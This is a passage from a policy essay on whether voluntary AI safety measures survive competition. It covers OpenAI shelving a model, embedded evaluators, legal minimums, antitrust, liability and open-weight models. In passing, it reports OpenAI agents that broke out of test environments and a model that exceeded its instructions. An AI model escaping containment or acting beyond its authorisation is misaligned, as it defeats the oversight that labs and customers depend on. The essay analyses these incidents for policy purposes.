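The race model doesn't explain these pauses well. In that model, a leader slows down because its lead allows it to, whereas OpenAI slowed down after its own agents had broken out. The model includes only success and disaster, with no warnings. Askell and colleagues' approach fits better, because an accident raises a company's estimate of how much carelessness would harm it. The accident may also raise the estimates of rivals that have had similar accidents.

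### The model OpenAI didn't release

On September 28, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but never did, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. In the meantime, its flagship was still GPT-6 Astra, which Anthropic undercut with Fable 5.2. OpenAI has published no estimate of the lost sales. Businesses in Ramp's sample still spent more on OpenAI's models in October, so a delay of several weeks did no obvious damage.

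Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may also have made commercial sense, because a company that lets an agent work in its files and email doesn't want one that exceeds its instructions. That fault made the model both less safe and less useful, so a lab can justify a delay like this on commercial as well as safety grounds. A classifier that blocks a biologist's legitimate question, by contrast, makes a model less useful in order to make it safer.

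### Outside evaluators

On October 15, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. About a month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that they publish independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

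Evaluators take up staff time and may embarrass the lab, but using them doesn't slow the model's answers or require the lab to store customers' prompts. OpenAI matched the measure quickly, and both programmes were still in place in early December, though that is too short a record to prove much. Evaluators who can't stop a release are also easier for a lab to accept than a regulator would be. The labs' commitment will be tested when an evaluator publishes something damaging just before a launch.

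### What lasted

Here are the main voluntary measures from both labs, including those whose costs and effects on customers are already familiar:

| Measure | Cost to the lab | Do customers notice? | Did a rival match it? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons classifiers | About 1% extra computing at Anthropic | Rarely | Yes | Kept, and cheaper than in 2025 |
| Embedded evaluators | Staff time, possible embarrassment | No | Yes | Kept for less than two months so far |
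| Vetting for advanced security work | Lost and delayed sales | Yes, security teams | Yes | Kept |
| Anthropic's two limits on military use | More than $150 million a year, before the government's retaliation | One very large customer | Partly | Kept |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Several weeks' sales of a better model | Only as a later release | No direct equivalent | Replaced by GPT-6.2 |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Delayed research, no figure | No | Partly | Ended, but new controls remain |
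| Compulsory 30-day data storage | Lost upgrades and new projects | Yes | No | Softened after 12 weeks |
| Anthropic's promise to pause alone | Little so far, but no upper limit | No | Partly | Dropped after 29 months |

Whether a voluntary safety measure survives competition seems to depend most on whether its cost is limited. The labs kept measures whose cost they could estimate, including an expensive one, and completed pauses that lasted days or weeks. But Anthropic abandoned the promise that could have stopped its business indefinitely.

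Whether customers notice a safety measure does not by itself determine whether it survives. Security teams notice vetting, but it has survived, probably because both leading labs require it. Customers also noticed compulsory data storage and could get better terms from OpenAI, so Anthropic compromised by letting customers hold the data themselves. Anthropic's promise to pause did not survive, even though it was invisible to customers.

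The three measures that a rival clearly matched all lasted. This supports Askell and colleagues, but it doesn't prove that matching made the measures last, because a low-overhead measure is easier to copy and to keep. Eight cases from two labs can't separate these explanations. The cases also leave out safeguards that the labs didn't try because they considered the overhead too high, which makes voluntary safety seem more durable than it is.

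### Legal minimums

A law can require every lab to adopt the same safety measure, which greatly reduces what each one loses by adopting it. Askell and colleagues think regulation and liability have raised the minimum safety standard for drug companies, which is why these companies don't usually race to the bottom on safety even though they also gain from reaching the market early.

Existing AI laws raise the minimum safety standard only slightly. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice under its AI Act require or encourage frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic says its own policy helped inspire these rules, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. So some voluntary measures survive by becoming law. But the law mostly requires labs to have a plan and follow it, and each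 lab still decides much of what its plan contains. When OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the California and EU rules, it said some of its internal practices went beyond what the law requires.

Penalties differ widely between California and the EU. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in as revenue every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for those nine months alone, roughly $33 billion, would be about $1 billion.

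OpenAI has asked for more state legislation and supports four California bills, including SB 813 on independent safety assessments, AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors and AB 1864 on biological threats. A lab that already pays for such measures has an interest in making its competitors pay too. That interest is no reason to reject the bills, but lawmakers should check whether compliance would cost a small competitor as much as it costs OpenAI.

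Proposals in Congress vary more widely. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. At the other end, Anthropic circulated a draft under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that catastrophic risk was imminent. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. A weak federal law that overrides state laws could cap safety requirements instead of setting a minimum. President Trump is unlikely to support either approach for now, having said in September that the US wouldn't be "putting on brakes".

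Askell and colleagues raise two other objections. The first is that regulators may know too little about the models to write good rules. This is still a serious problem. Anthropic couldn't tell whether its own models had crossed some of its thresholds, so a regulator would struggle to do so from outside. The second is that companies can move to a country with looser rules. This is less of a threat than it was in 2019, because the EU and California rules apply to companies that sell there, wherever they are based, and a frontier lab would lose a great deal by leaving either market.

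### Agreements between labs

Labs could also agree on limits themselves. By August 2026 all the frontier companies had signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, Axios reported, and at a staff meeting in September Altman raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause. OpenAI followed with several proposals. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting, and *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured evidence of safety before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

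OpenAI made the most ambitious proposal on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. According to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, but does not specify where the first threshold lies or what evidence would pass the check. OpenAI also decided to publish changes over time in its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text.

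Armstrong and colleagues' result suggests that this openness is risky. If every lab publishes exactly how capable its models are, a leader that sees a close rival may cut precautions to stay ahead. But an agreement based on capability thresholds requires somebody to measure capability. Labs could instead show their figures to an independent evaluator, who would tell the others only whether everyone had complied. METR already has access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, though neither lab has given it that job.

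Competition law limits what labs can agree to do. In the US, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts condemn plain agreements to fix prices or restrict output without considering whether they have benefits. A joint pause could look like such an agreement, since the labs would be agreeing not to release better products. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

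Competitors can also break the law by agreeing on technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement limited exhaust cleaning, so one among labs to raise safety would be much easier to defend. But labs that agree on one level of monitoring may also be agreeing not to offer anything better.

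Shared tests, incident reports and research on safeguards carry much less legal risk than a shared release calendar, particularly if an independent body writes the standards, any lab can join, and each lab sets its own prices and launch dates. Askell and colleagues likewise say that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on research. Labs would probably want a law or explicit government approval before agreeing to a pause.

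Voluntary measures are also difficult to enforce. Askell and colleagues compare two voluntary schemes, Responsible Care in the American chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties. OpenAI says it will build voluntary standards "with or without government support", but the nuclear example suggests that such support makes a large difference.

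### Buyers' own standards

Large customers could make safeguards a condition of purchase. Because a small share of businesses provides most of the labs' revenue, a few hundred companies acting separately could have more influence than most regulators. For example, a bank might require independent evaluation of any agent that can move money, and every lab that wanted the bank's business would have to comply.

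So far buyers have mostly used this power to protect themselves. The companies that objected to Fable's retention rule wanted Anthropic to store less of their data, even though storing it helps catch misuse. The Pentagon demanded fewer restrictions.

This is what we would expect from Askell and colleagues' argument about outsiders. A hospital suffers if an agent deletes its records, so it will pay for an agent that doesn't. The hospital gains almost nothing from a classifier that stops a stranger from making a weapon. Standards for auditors, like those in the California bills, could help buyers compare labs on reliability and security, but they wouldn't give buyers a reason to pay for protecting outsiders.

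### Liability

Liability can protect people who never bought the product. If a lab has to compensate everyone its model harms, a safeguard that prevents harm also saves the lab money. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $5 billion court judgment by one percentage point. The expected saving is also $50 million a year, so the safeguard breaks even before counting any customers it wins or loses. In the cooperation model, liability reduces what a company gains by cutting back on safety while its rival remains careful.

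In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The court hasn't decided the case.

The threat of liability is weakest for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a catastrophe does $500 billion of damage and the lab can pay only $50 billion, it has a financial reason to spend at most a tenth of what the safeguard is worth to society. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate accidents, but no insurer could cover a pandemic.

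Court cases can also last for years, and by then the model that caused the harm will be obsolete. Proof is difficult too, since an attacker may have used several models along with ordinary search engines. Liability can also discourage openness, because a lab's own risk reports are strong evidence for the people suing it. A law could reduce this problem by giving some legal protection to labs that publish their risks and follow an approved standard, but a weak standard would shield careless labs.

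### Models anyone can download

The strongest objection to all these remedies is that most of them do not constrain open-weight models. A developer in China might ignore a California law, sign no agreement with American labs and have no American assets for a court to seize. Once people have downloaded its model, no one can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. Stricter rules for closed labs might push some customers towards models with no safeguards.

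A law can apply to more than the developer. Few people can run the best open-weight models on their own machines, so most use a hosting company, which a government can require to screen requests or keep records. Regulators can also find and fine companies that build products on these models. The EU's AI Act exempts many open-weight models from some of its duties, but not those that pose systemic risk. Such rules wouldn't stop a well-funded criminal group with its own chips, but they would keep most ordinary businesses from avoiding regulation just by switching models.

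The objection is also strong against classifiers that block widely available knowledge, since a determined attacker can get the same help from a downloaded model, but it is weak against controls on training. OpenAI's escaped agents were among the most capable anywhere, and sealing their test environments made the public safer even though no open-weight developer did the same. During the few months before open-weight models catch up, frontier labs' safeguards cover dangers that exist nowhere else, and defenders can use that time to fix software and prepare.

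Open-weight models are about three months behind, which also limits how long closed labs can hold back together. A two-week joint pause would barely change the gap, but a six-month pause would probably let open-weight developers catch up in most fields, unless they depend on copying the closed models' answers. A longer pause would therefore need China's participation. Condon reported that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on AI safety, but this is far short of an agreement to pause.
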